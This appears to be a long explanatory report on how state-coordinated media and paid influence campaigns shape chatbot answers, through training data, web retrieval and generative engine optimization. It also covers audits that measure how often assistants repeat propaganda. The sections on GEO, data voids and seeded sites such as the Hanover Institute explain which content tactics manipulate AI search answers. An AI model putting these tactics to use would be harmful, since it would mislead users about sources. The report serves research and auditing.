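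A reviewer pointed out that earlier work had already found such gaps between languages. The link to state-coordinated text is new, and it depends on the first three studies. The comparison also lacks a neutral baseline, because English-language writing about China has framings of its own. A more favourable answer in Chinese is therefore not necessarily the more distorted one. If state-coordinated text also makes English answers more favourable, as it did somewhat in Llama, the gap between languages understates its total effect.

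The developer may matter more than the language. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o 99% of the time. That difference could come from Chinese regulation, a larger share of Chinese training text, or both.

The fifth study used questions that people had really asked, rather than ones written by the researchers. It drew 822 Chinese-language prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model's answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

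The team also estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and in about 30% the user asked a question. The essays could spread a framing further than the answers, since other people may read them without knowing a model wrote them. WildChat's users are unlikely to be typical of everyone who asks an assistant questions in Chinese, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

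### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, the team looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They needed languages whose text comes mostly from one country, because a government has little control over what people write about it in a language many countries share. They called this property language exclusivity and chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Swedish, Vietnamese and Turkmen qualify, but Spanish and Arabic are spoken in too many countries.

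The team asked about 134 questions on each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in English. For countries with the freest press, Claude's answers differed little between languages, and GPT's were sometimes more critical in the national language.

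The differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude. The researchers attribute this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging named politicians. If they are right, post-training can hide a model's leaning on some questions but not others.

This is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to publish more text online. The comparison also combines the effects of governments publishing praise and preventing criticism. The Llama experiment tested only the effect of adding favourable articles, but a government that published nothing and silenced every critic might produce the same pattern.

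### Rival explanations

Chinese writing may be more favourable to China than English writing is, whoever writes it. The Llama experiment suggests that this explains part of the gap, because even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model more favourable. It also suggests that scripting has an additional effect, because scripted news shifted the model more than unscripted news on similar topics. However, the topics were matched only by categories as broad as "business and finance", so the scripted articles may have covered more flattering events. Using ordinary web pages as a control may instead understate the state's influence, since the people who write them are also subject to censorship. For the commercial models, nobody can say how much of the 75.3% comes from scripted text and how much from Chinese text in general.

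Cultural differences could produce a similar gap if, for example, people writing in Chinese were more polite about all governments. The near-even split on questions about other countries counts against this, though it is an average, and some questions leaned strongly one way and some the other. In the 37-country study, the team also asked about the United States and China, instead of the home country, in each national language. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries somewhat favoured China. Ordinary patriotism is also a poor explanation, because it should make Norwegian answers kinder to Norway. These checks don't rule out a cultural difference that happened to follow press freedom and applied only to writing about one's own country.

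The 37-country result could also have come from the English answers, if English-language writers are harsher about unfree countries. To check this, the team repeated part of the study with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The pattern held except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the comparison language.

Language models did most of the judging, and they may have their own preferences about style or politics. The nine human judges provide the best evidence against this objection. In the fourth study, using human labels to correct the language model's errors hardly changed the estimates. For the 37 countries, using GPT-4o instead of Claude Opus to judge Claude's answers gave similar results. Showing the judge the answers in the national language rather than English weakened the pattern for Claude but did not remove it. The human checks covered only the fourth study, so the evidence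 is weaker for languages such as Turkmen, in which the judging model may be less reliable.

All the commercial models in the main results were obsolete by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers reran the audits on newer ones and put the results on a project website. According to their summary for Good Authority, GPT-5.5, then the latest ChatGPT model, showed the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries. They also updated the Claude results and added recent DeepSeek and Grok models, and they report that the findings held. The replication shows that the gap was not a quirk of models from 2023 and 2024 and that later improvements in training had not removed it. It adds little evidence about the cause, because the newer models' training data is just as secret.

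That secrecy is the hardest problem to get around. The memorised passages make it very likely that the companies trained on some state-coordinated text, but they don't show how much. Post-training could also differ between languages. If a company had used fewer critical examples in Chinese than in English, its model could show the same gap without any influence from state media. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative does. Their argument is persuasive that an influence exists, but much less so about its size. Measuring the size would require comparing models trained with and without the text, as it would for the Pravda network.

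### How a source loses its name

Waight and colleagues compare the process to laundering because it "severs information and opinion from their source". Someone who reads Xinhua can see that a state agency wrote the article and discount it accordingly, but a ChatGPT user who gets the same definition of democracy sees only that it came from an American company's assistant. The user might also assume that the assistant weighed many sources, when on some subjects one government supplied much of the text.

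Much of this text no longer identified the government as its source by the time it was used to train models. The government wrote the scripts, newspapers printed them as their own articles, and passages then spread to sites unrelated to news. The training corpus often does not record the original source, so an assistant often could not cite it even if its developer wanted it to.

Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, applies the laundering metaphor to the whole finding and concludes that readers should "expect your chatbot to parrot propaganda". This overstates the evidence. The models reproduced state wording when the researchers supplied the first half of a passage. Their answers to ordinary questions were usually more favourable in one language than in another, but many may still have been critical. Laundering also normally implies a plan,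 whereas the researchers believe the influence so far has been unintentional, though they worry that governments will now have a reason to seek it.

### Three conditions and the case of vaccine schedules

The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large share of the text on a subject, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country.

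State media meet the first condition partly because they do not depend on subscriptions, so they can leave their articles open to crawlers. The third condition removes competing text. Suppose a government publishes 300 articles about its own record in the national language, and other people write 200 in that language and 2,700 in English. The government's articles make up 60% of those in the national language. If it translated all 300 into English, they would make up only 10% of the English articles.

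The second condition fits less easily with the experiments on planted facts, in which models usually learned more from varied wording than from repetition. Consistent phrasing does help a model memorise a slogan. But the scripted articles shared a message as well as wording, and the Llama experiment did not separate the two, so the shared message may be what changed the answers.

All of the conditions can be met without propaganda or any intent to influence a model. To test this, the team used childhood vaccination schedules, which differ between countries and which health ministries publish in standard wording. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should receive a given dose.

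The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language. Many countries recommend the same ages as the United States, so the team focused on the 487 recommendations that differ. For these, the models were more likely to give a country's own schedule when the country had a larger share of the language's speakers. GPT-4o gave the country's schedule an estimated 8% of the time when that share was 60%, and about 17% when it was 98%.

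Health ministries publish these schedules for parents and doctors, with no apparent intent to influence chatbots. Yet their text seems to influence answers in the same way that state-coordinated news does, though the effect is small. Even in the languages most exclusive to one country, GPT-4o gave the local schedule only about one time in six. The strongest influence on the answers was American, and a parent who asked in the national language would often have received a schedule that the country's own doctors do not follow.

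## How framings enter through web search

State media influence a model's weights slowly, through years of publishing and months of training. A page can enter an assistant's answers through web search much sooner. Influencing an answer this way also takes far less text, because a retrieved page competes only with the few other search results and what the model learned in training.

### From question to cited answer

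Suppose someone asks an assistant with web search why the Aldmoor bridge fell. Companies keep many details of their systems secret, but most follow roughly the same five steps.

The model first turns the question into search queries, such as "Aldmoor bridge collapse cause", "Aldmoor bridge inspection" and "Aldmoor bridge March flood". The last query already contains an explanation, which the model may have learned in training. Because that query mentions the flood, it will mostly find pages that discuss the flood.

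A search engine then returns a ranked list for each query, and software fetches the text of the top few pages. Pages further down have no effect on the answer. If half of 300 articles about Aldmoor blame budget cuts, but six of the top ten results are the water board's page and five reprints of the press office's statement, the text given to the model will be mostly about the flood.

Next, software cuts the pages into passages and picks those that best match the query. A common method turns the query and each passage into lists of hundreds of numbers and treats each list as an arrow. A passage's score is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the query's, which is 1 when they point the same way. Passages that resemble the query in subject and wording tend to score well. A page titled "Why did the Aldmoor bridge fall?" that gives its answer in the first sentence would probably score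 higher than page 60 of the engineering report, where the cause appears as "fatigue fracture of the hanger pin". Cutting up a page also removes context. A notice at the bottom about who paid for the page will rarely be in the passage that the model reads.

The model receives the chosen passages together with the question and writes a single answer, which can repeat a page's framing without attributing it. If a passage reads "The water board blames the collapse on record floodwater", the model could write "According to the water board, record floodwater caused the collapse", or just "Record floodwater caused the collapse". The second version reads like the assistant's own finding.

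Attribution helps less with omissions. If none of the passages mentions the cracked pin, the answer will leave it out unless the model remembers it from training, and the reader won't be able to tell from an "according to" that anything is missing. Several passages from one publisher can also look like agreement between sources. That could matter a good deal, since Schuster and colleagues found that repetition was enough to reverse models' preference for credible sources.

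Finally, the assistant attaches links, either while writing or afterwards, by matching finished sentences to pages. The linked page may have supplied the whole explanation or only a date.

### Data voids and loaded questions

A data void is a question that few reliable pages address, so whatever someone has published dominates the search results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. An hour after the Aldmoor collapse, a search might find only the press office's statement about the flood. Reporters would fill that void within days, but a void around a narrow question can last for years because only interested parties have a reason to write about it. Alyukov and colleagues thought data voids explained chatbots' references to Pravda sites better than successful grooming did.

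Heavily covered subjects have voids too. Thousands of articles may discuss a war without any containing the exact question a user types. Someone who publishes a page under that question faces little competition for the wording.

A loaded question makes it easier for a framing to enter through search. "Who let the Aldmoor bridge fall?" implies that somebody was at fault. The search query carries the same implication, so the assistant finds pages that blame somebody, and its answer names the council. "Was the Aldmoor flood the worst in a century?" leads just as reliably to the river records. Both answers may be accurate, but the user has supplied part of the framing, perhaps without meaning to, and the pages found by the search have supplied the rest. Pages written for a loaded question probably have less influence on people who ask a neutral one, unless the assistant adds the loaded words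 when it rewrites the question.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter out misinformation. It supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids in people who used screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts about it in early 2024 and put two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review.

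Anyone who read the papers would have noticed that they were fake. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements listed colleagues at the Starship Enterprise and funding from the Lord of the Rings.

By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini said that excessive blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

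Some scientists were fooled too and cited the preprints in their own work, apparently without reading them. A journal later retracted one paper that cited them, and the preprint server has since taken both preprints down. Such citations can make seeded text harder to remove, because a search can still find the disease in a journal after the original pages are gone.

No medical literature on bixonimania existed, so the name was a nearly perfect data void, and a search for it could find little besides the team's own pages. The questions about eyelids were a harder test because real medical pages also cover that subject. The claim that the disease exists is false, but the diagnosis also works as a framing because it presents tired eyes as a disorder with a name and a cause.

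Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how text travels through training data, but the case can't establish that the text took this route. The chatbots gave these answers within a few months of the first posts, which is quick for text to take effect through training. Copilot was built around web search, so its answer, at least, more likely came from retrieval. Asking the same questions with search switched off would have helped separate the two routes. That test would no longer be clean, because bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page and has been in the news, so a model that recognises the name may have learned it from articles about the hoax.

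### What generative engine optimization measures

Osmanovic Thunström's team made no effort to look credible, but an industry now helps clients do so. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or formatting pages so that AI search systems are more likely to use and cite them. Gadi Evron, who runs an Israeli cybersecurity company, compares it to search engine optimization in Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels turning ChatGPT*. GEO practitioners work out which sources influence AI answers, much as search engine optimizers work out which websites shape search results.

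Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). For each query in a set of 10,000, they took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer that cited them. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and checked whether it took up more of the answer. The most successful rewrites added quotations, statistics or references, and raised the page's visibility by up to 40%. Filling a page with keywords, an old method for ranking higher in search engines, did not help.

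Their simplest measure of visibility is a share of words:

visibility = words in sentences that cite the page ÷ words in the whole answer

Another version gives more weight to sentences near the start. Neither takes any account of what the sentences say about the page. Suppose an assistant gives two people these answers about Aldmoor, citing the water board for the first sentence and a newspaper for the second:

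- "Record floodwater washed the gravel from under a pier, and the bridge collapsed. The town's auditor has criticised the council for postponing three inspections."
- "The water board blames the flood, but its statement omits the cracked pin. The town's auditor has criticised the council for postponing three inspections."

The first sentence has 13 words in both answers and the second has 11, so the water board's visibility is 13/24, or 54%, in each. Yet one answer adopts the board's explanation and the other criticises it. Aggarwal and colleagues also had a language model rate citations for qualities such as relevance and influence. Those ratings are more relevant to framing, but the researchers did not record whose account of a problem the answer adopted.

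Later work casts doubt on how much rewriting achieves even for visibility. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested such methods on question answering and product recommendation. Most had little effect, some pushed a page down, and the gains shrank as more competing pages used the same methods. Moving a page higher in the list of sources given to the model, which is the aim of ordinary search engine optimization, worked much better. A contractor who promises to change chatbots' answers may therefore be selling mostly a better search ranking.

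### Clock Tower X

The best-documented attempt to buy a framing comes from the Israeli government, largely because of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The law requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts and the material they distribute. Campaigns run from outside the United States seldom produce such records.

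In August 2025 Israel's foreign ministry hired Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, through the French advertising group Havas. Most of the $6 million contract concerned social media for young Americans, but Clock Tower X also agreed to supply "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, reported. The contract's measure of performance is "sentiment movement" among the people the firm reaches, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. This measures public opinion and would not show whether any chatbot had changed its explanation.

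Parscale's firm set up at least 11 websites. Justorium covers law, Paxpoint covers peace efforts, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a company in which the firm invests, built a simulated AI platform to see which content the platform would pick up. Well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone did best, which is roughly what Aggarwal and colleagues had found.

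Most of the sites average only a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to an investigation by the news outlet Drop Site excerpted in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*.

Coverage of the war with Iran shows the kind of framing the client was paying for. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) describes articles that appeared within days of the first American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. They presented the war as one that Iran had started in 1979, the bombing of its interior ministry as an advance for human rights, and the killing of Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader, as inevitable. In Entman's terms, these articles supply a cause and a moral judgment. Other articles make claims that a fact-checker could test, such as that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist groups.

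News reports often put the price of the campaign at $46.5 million. Israel raised the original $6 million to $9 million in December 2025, with the extra money going to advertising. By May 2026 the firm had received over $15 million, according to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026). A schedule that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October, totaling $31.5 million. The reported figure probably comes from adding this total to the $15 million.

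Only part of that sum paid for websites aimed at chatbots, and the amount is unknown. The June schedule labels every payment "Digital Advertising". Of the first $15 million, Parscale's firm passed about $6 million to SparkFire, a company whose AI sends Americans personalised text messages, and just under $5 million to a Republican strategist's firm for services such as media placement and polling. Parscale's firm also spent over $500,000 on advertising with a subsidiary of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where he is an executive.

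Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the sites were meant to influence search engines and chatbots, but denied that they were a "foreign influence campaign". He said that the firm was correcting false claims by Iran, that its facts were in line with US policy, and that it had disclosed everything in its filings. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that the work only makes a client's facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation.

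Each site carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. But The Intercept points out that someone using ChatGPT or Claude would have to ask for sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to see the notice.

### The Hanover Institute

A second contractor, Piro, imitated a research institute. Piro is a small New York media company owned by its founders, Daniel Rosenberg and Timothy Piper. It registered as a foreign agent on 2 June 2026, and its *Registration Statement* (2026) lists its client as Havas Media Germany, acting for Israel's government advertising agency, LaPam. In August, a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports about Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism.

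Between 6 and 14 August it published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words, or about 4,500 words each, according to a Guardian count cited in *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (2026), an article in +972 Magazine. It published 73 of them on just two of those days. None named an author, and nearly all had titles that resembled questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?"

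Language models probably wrote most of the text. GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, classed all 12 reports tested for Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) as AI-written, 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Another detector, Pangram, classed the three reports tested for 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* as AI-written, apart from their bibliographies. Detectors make mistakes, but the pace of publication also suggests AI writing.

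The reports show how a source can frame an issue without obvious falsehood. In the Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026), the answer begins "No court has entered a verdict on war crimes in Gaza". It then counts zero trials and zero convictions, and treats the International Criminal Court's pre-trial stage as the furthest that any court has gone. All of this describes court proceedings, although the question was about conduct. A reader could accept all of it and conclude that the accusation is weak, even though courts seldom finish trials during a war. A page with the opposite slant could list every organisation that has alleged war crimes without mentioning that no trial has taken place.

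The report on starvation uses a similar reframing and labels it as one: "The reframe is the denominator." It then argues that findings by several organisations are still only assertions, and that one more would not amount to a court ruling.

The Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) used a language model to read the transcripts of 36 popular YouTube videos and flag contested claims that the narrator stated as fact. Nineteen videos contained at least one. Of 50 such claims, 30 matched the Palestinian narrative, 19 the Israeli one and one neither. The method is more careful than the word "propaganda" suggests, since it also treats calling Hamas a terror organisation as taking a side. But it measures only whether a narrator attributes a claim, not how well the evidence supports it, so a list of partisan verdicts includes the Guardian's statement that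 Israel had killed more than 64,000 Palestinians in Gaza.

Some of the site's content departs from the Israeli government's line. Responsible Statecraft found a report there that called the evidence linking foreign funding of universities to antisemitic incidents weak, although Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted the idea of such a link. Such exceptions may lead people, and possibly models, to treat the site as more credible.

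The cost is uncertain here too, but $100,000 seems more likely than the $900,000 some articles give. The larger figure is the total of a work order dated 30 April, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). That order is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", includes $400,000 for video production, and mentions neither AI nor the Hanover Institute. A later document, for $100,000, covers "factual, source-supported informational materials", which fits the reports much better. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) also gives $100,000 as the campaign's budget. If that is right, each of the first 124 reports cost about $800 at most.

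The evidence that the reports are meant for chatbots is indirect, because Piro did not state this purpose in its filings. The site has a file that makes it easier for language models to read. The American start-up Res, which helps companies appear in AI answers, built it. Piro advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization", and its website offers content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Rosenberg told Politico, which first reported the campaign, that Israel had hired Piro to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and counter misinformation.

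The site's "about" page says it omits authors' names because readers should judge the sources rather than the author, and because the subject attracts harassment. It also says that every page names Piro as distributor. The copies filed with the Justice Department on 7 August do carry that notice, but +972 Magazine reports that the site originally claimed to have no external funding. A search system that extracts only the opening paragraphs would miss the notice.

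### Other governments and companies

Israel's contracts are unusually visible, but other governments do similar things. No published contract commits the Pravda network or the Chinese firms known as Glassbridge to changing chatbots' framings, so researchers have had to infer their purpose from how their sites behave. Comparing only what governments have disclosed would therefore make Israel look more exceptional than it probably is.

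The trade's usual customers are companies. Piro markets its service to brands, and its website describes a reader who is "deciding whether to buy". 404 Media reports that the firm scores Reddit threads, video transcripts, product reviews and other pages by how much they influence AI answers. The firm then looks for data voids, where a brand's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing", and strengthens the story there.

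The methods would work equally well for a manufacturer that wanted assistants to blame a run of accidents on careless users rather than a faulty part. FARA would not apply to an American manufacturer working for itself, so the public would probably never see the contract. Only the company and its contractor would see the whole campaign, and both would have reasons to keep quiet if it worked. The public mostly sees advertising by the contractors, who have an interest in making their methods sound effective.

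### Citations and changed explanations

Several news organisations have tested whether chatbots use the Israeli-funded sites. Politico's test produced the main positive result for the Hanover Institute, and Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* summarises it. Midlane (2026) repeated the test for Novara Media in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, which also reports a test by the Jerusalem Post.

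| Tester | Sites | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, April 2026 | Clock Tower X's | ChatGPT cited none, although the question borrowed wording from one of the sites |
| Washington Examiner, 2026 | Clock Tower X's | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited none |
| Drop Site, July 2026 | Clock Tower X's | Some chatbots often cited the sites, and Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on them, in Responsible Statecraft's summary |
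| Politico, August 2026 | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited it in answers to neutral questions |
| Novara Media, August 2026 | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use it |
| Jerusalem Post, August 2026 | Hanover Institute | Perplexity relied heavily on it when asked "Is the IDF the most moral army?" |

The results differ but don't contradict one another, because the testers asked different questions at different times and search results change. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude searches through another company's infrastructure, so its results can vary from one moment to the next. The Jerusalem Post's question is also almost identical to the title of a Hanover report, "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?", and the site's design would favour such a match. The tests establish that assistants sometimes retrieve and cite these pages, but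 they don't give a reliable estimate of how often.

An assistant can cite a page without adopting its explanation. It might cite Hanover for a poll result but take its account of the war from elsewhere, or cite Hanover as an example of government messaging. The phrase "relied heavily" in the Jerusalem Post's test suggests more influence than a citation alone, but it describes one assistant's answer to one loaded question. Politis notes that Politico's citations do not prove that the campaign influenced the models' overall output. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were incorporating information from its sites, but declined to publish any data.

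Drop Site makes the boldest claim, declaring in its headline that Israel's effort to train chatbots is working. It attributes this to disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data. This claim has the same problems as the claims about Pravda. Copilot and Gemini can search the web, so an answer that echoes a site may not have come from training. It may not have come from the site either, because many politicians, columnists and official spokespeople make the same arguments as Clock Tower X's sites.

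A more direct test would hold everything constant except the seeded page. An investigator could save the passages that an assistant retrieved for a question, then have the model answer 200 times with all of them and 200 times with the seeded passage removed. Suppose the water board's page is the seeded one, and the flood is the dominant explanation in 110 answers with it and 60 without it. The page would have raised the flood's share from 30% to 55%. The 95% confidence interval for that 25-point difference runs from about 16 to 34 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. If the share stayed at 30% with the page included, even though the assistant cited it every time, the campaign would have gained citations without changing the framing.

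## Measuring how often assistants repeat planted framings

The newsrooms that tested the Israeli-funded sites asked only a few questions each. Larger audits, which put a fixed set of questions to several assistants and score the answers, have mostly covered Russian propaganda. Their headline figures range from 5% to about 35%. The auditors counted different things and asked very different questions, so these figures are not estimates of the same quantity.

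### Six audits

The most quoted figure comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), which found that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. Analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 of the 207 false claims they had found on the network and prompted ten chatbots with each claim in three ways. The following month, Alyukov and colleagues tried 13 prompts on four chatbots, including five prompts from NewsGuard's report, but only 5% of the answers supported a false claim.

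The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, counted the sources chatbots cited instead of the claims they repeated. Its report *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that 18% of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources tied to the Russian state. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) gives the results of a later test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR, which again used false claims but added Chinese and Iranian propaganda to the Russian.

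Two studies from late 2026 are far larger. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for the NATO-accredited Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga, examines assistants' answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an audit in which software wrote the questions and scored the answers.

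| Audit | Questions and languages | Assistants | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each worded three ways, in English | 10 | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 33.6% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts built on false claims, in English | 4 | Answers that supported the claim; answers that referred to Pravda sites | 5% and 8% of 416 answers |
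| Maristany de las Casas (ISD), October 2025 | 15 questions, each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish | 4 | Answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources | 18% of 300 answers |
| NPR with NewsGuard, August 2026 | 15 false claims, each worded two ways, in English | 6 | Answers that debunked the claim | About three-quarters of 180 answers |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues (StratCom), November 2026 | Election questions in Russian, English and Latvian | 4 | Answers that cited sources a hostile state owned or influenced | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian (18,263 answers in all) |
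| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine | 5 | Answers aligned with Kremlin narratives | Under 10%, even for questions about those narratives (nearly 90,000 answers in all) |

### Repeating a claim and citing a source

Repeating a claim, leaving it uncorrected and citing its source are three separate outcomes. In NewsGuard's test, the chatbots repeated a false claim in 151 of the 450 answers, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article that made one, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never show sources, which explains some of these. Some of the 56 answers were also correct. One chatbot denied that Donald Trump had ordered the closure of an American base in Greece, then listed three Pravda articles claiming he had. The 33% figure measures how often the chatbots got Pravda's stories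 wrong, whatever the source of the error, though NewsGuard presented it as a measure of Pravda's reach into chatbots.

Answers that repeat a claim and then hedge are hard to score. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report; pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating it. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

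NewsGuard's 2025 rules would count that answer as misinformation, because they include claims repeated "only with a caveat urging caution". NPR checked whether an answer began correctly, whether it analysed the premise or the source accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria was a debunk, one that met none was a complete failure, and any other was "muddled". Alyukov and colleagues marked an answer as support only if it confirmed the claim, so they might well have passed this one. They also accuse NewsGuard of lumping together claims that chatbots repeated and those they flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules do not count a flagged claim as misinformation, but they do treat a claim repeated with a caveat the same as one repeated without.

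The chatbots' debunking rate rose from 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 test to about 75% in its 2026 test. The comparison has to use this rate because it is the one NPR published for chatbots. Chatbots may well have improved, but the second test used different claims and left out the most hostile of the three wordings.

Refusals also make these rates harder to interpret. In 2025 the chatbots gave no real answer 18% of the time, and leaving out those cases raises the share of false answers from 34% to 41%. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the overall rate of false answers that NewsGuard found on news topics rose from 18% to 35% in a year, during which chatbots stopped declining to answer. Some of that increase would have happened even if the answers they gave had become no less accurate. For example, an assistant that declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 of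 the other 60 wrong has an error rate of 20%. If it starts answering every question and the same share of its answers is wrong, the rate rises to 33%.

Citations are the easiest outcome to count, which is partly why auditors choose them. In a memo accompanying its *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argued for studying citations alone because bias depends on context and has no universal standard. The point about context is fair, and it applies to citations too. One of ISD's neutral questions asked about the main obstacles to peace between Ukraine and Russia. An assistant that cites the Russian foreign ministry for Russia's demands is doing what a newspaper would do, but ISD would still count the answer.

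A citation also doesn't prove that the cited page supplied the statement beside it. NPR mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. In NPR's own test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a claim. Those sources may have caused the failures, or a lack of reliable coverage of some claims may have led to both poor sources and poor answers.

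Of the six audits, only Greene and Shapiro's separates all three outcomes, and the best assistant differs by outcome. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective when presenting it, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with Kremlin positions. In ISD's test a year earlier, ChatGPT cited more Russian state-attributed sources than the other three chatbots, but the same model could do that and still rarely align with Kremlin positions.

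### How the questions change the rate

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network. He had not banned it, but six of the chatbots gave reasons for the ban. Most people never ask an assistant this question.

A chatbot can fail a false-premise question without having absorbed any propaganda. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about BBC News stories, usually within a day of publication. Models that scored 88–96% on accurate questions dropped to 19–70% when the researchers added a false detail to the premise. The worst model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers had invented these details, so no campaign had planted them. A false-premise audit therefore measures both how readily a chatbot goes along with its user and how much propaganda has reached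 it. An auditor can't separate the two without a control set of falsehoods that nobody has spread online.

In ISD's study, Maristany de las Casas tested the effect of wording by writing a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" question on each of five topics. On military recruitment, the neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers, while the biased one asked when Ukraine would surrender, given its recruitment challenges. The malicious one, written as if by a journalist, asked for examples of Ukraine doing things like grabbing men off the street to conscript them. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones.

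The headline figure is an average of these three rates, weighted by how many questions of each kind the auditor asked:

headline = 11% × neutral share + 18% × biased share + 24% × malicious share

ISD used equal numbers, so its headline figure was (11 + 18 + 24) ÷ 3, or 17.7%. The table applies the same three rates to other mixes, including some that roughly match those other auditors chose.

| Neutral | Biased | Malicious | Headline | Mix similar to |
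|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 11.0% | |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 12.0% | |
| 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | ISD's 2026 US election audit |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 14.5% | NPR |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 17.7% | ISD in 2025, NewsGuard in 2025 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 21.0% | |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 24.0% | |

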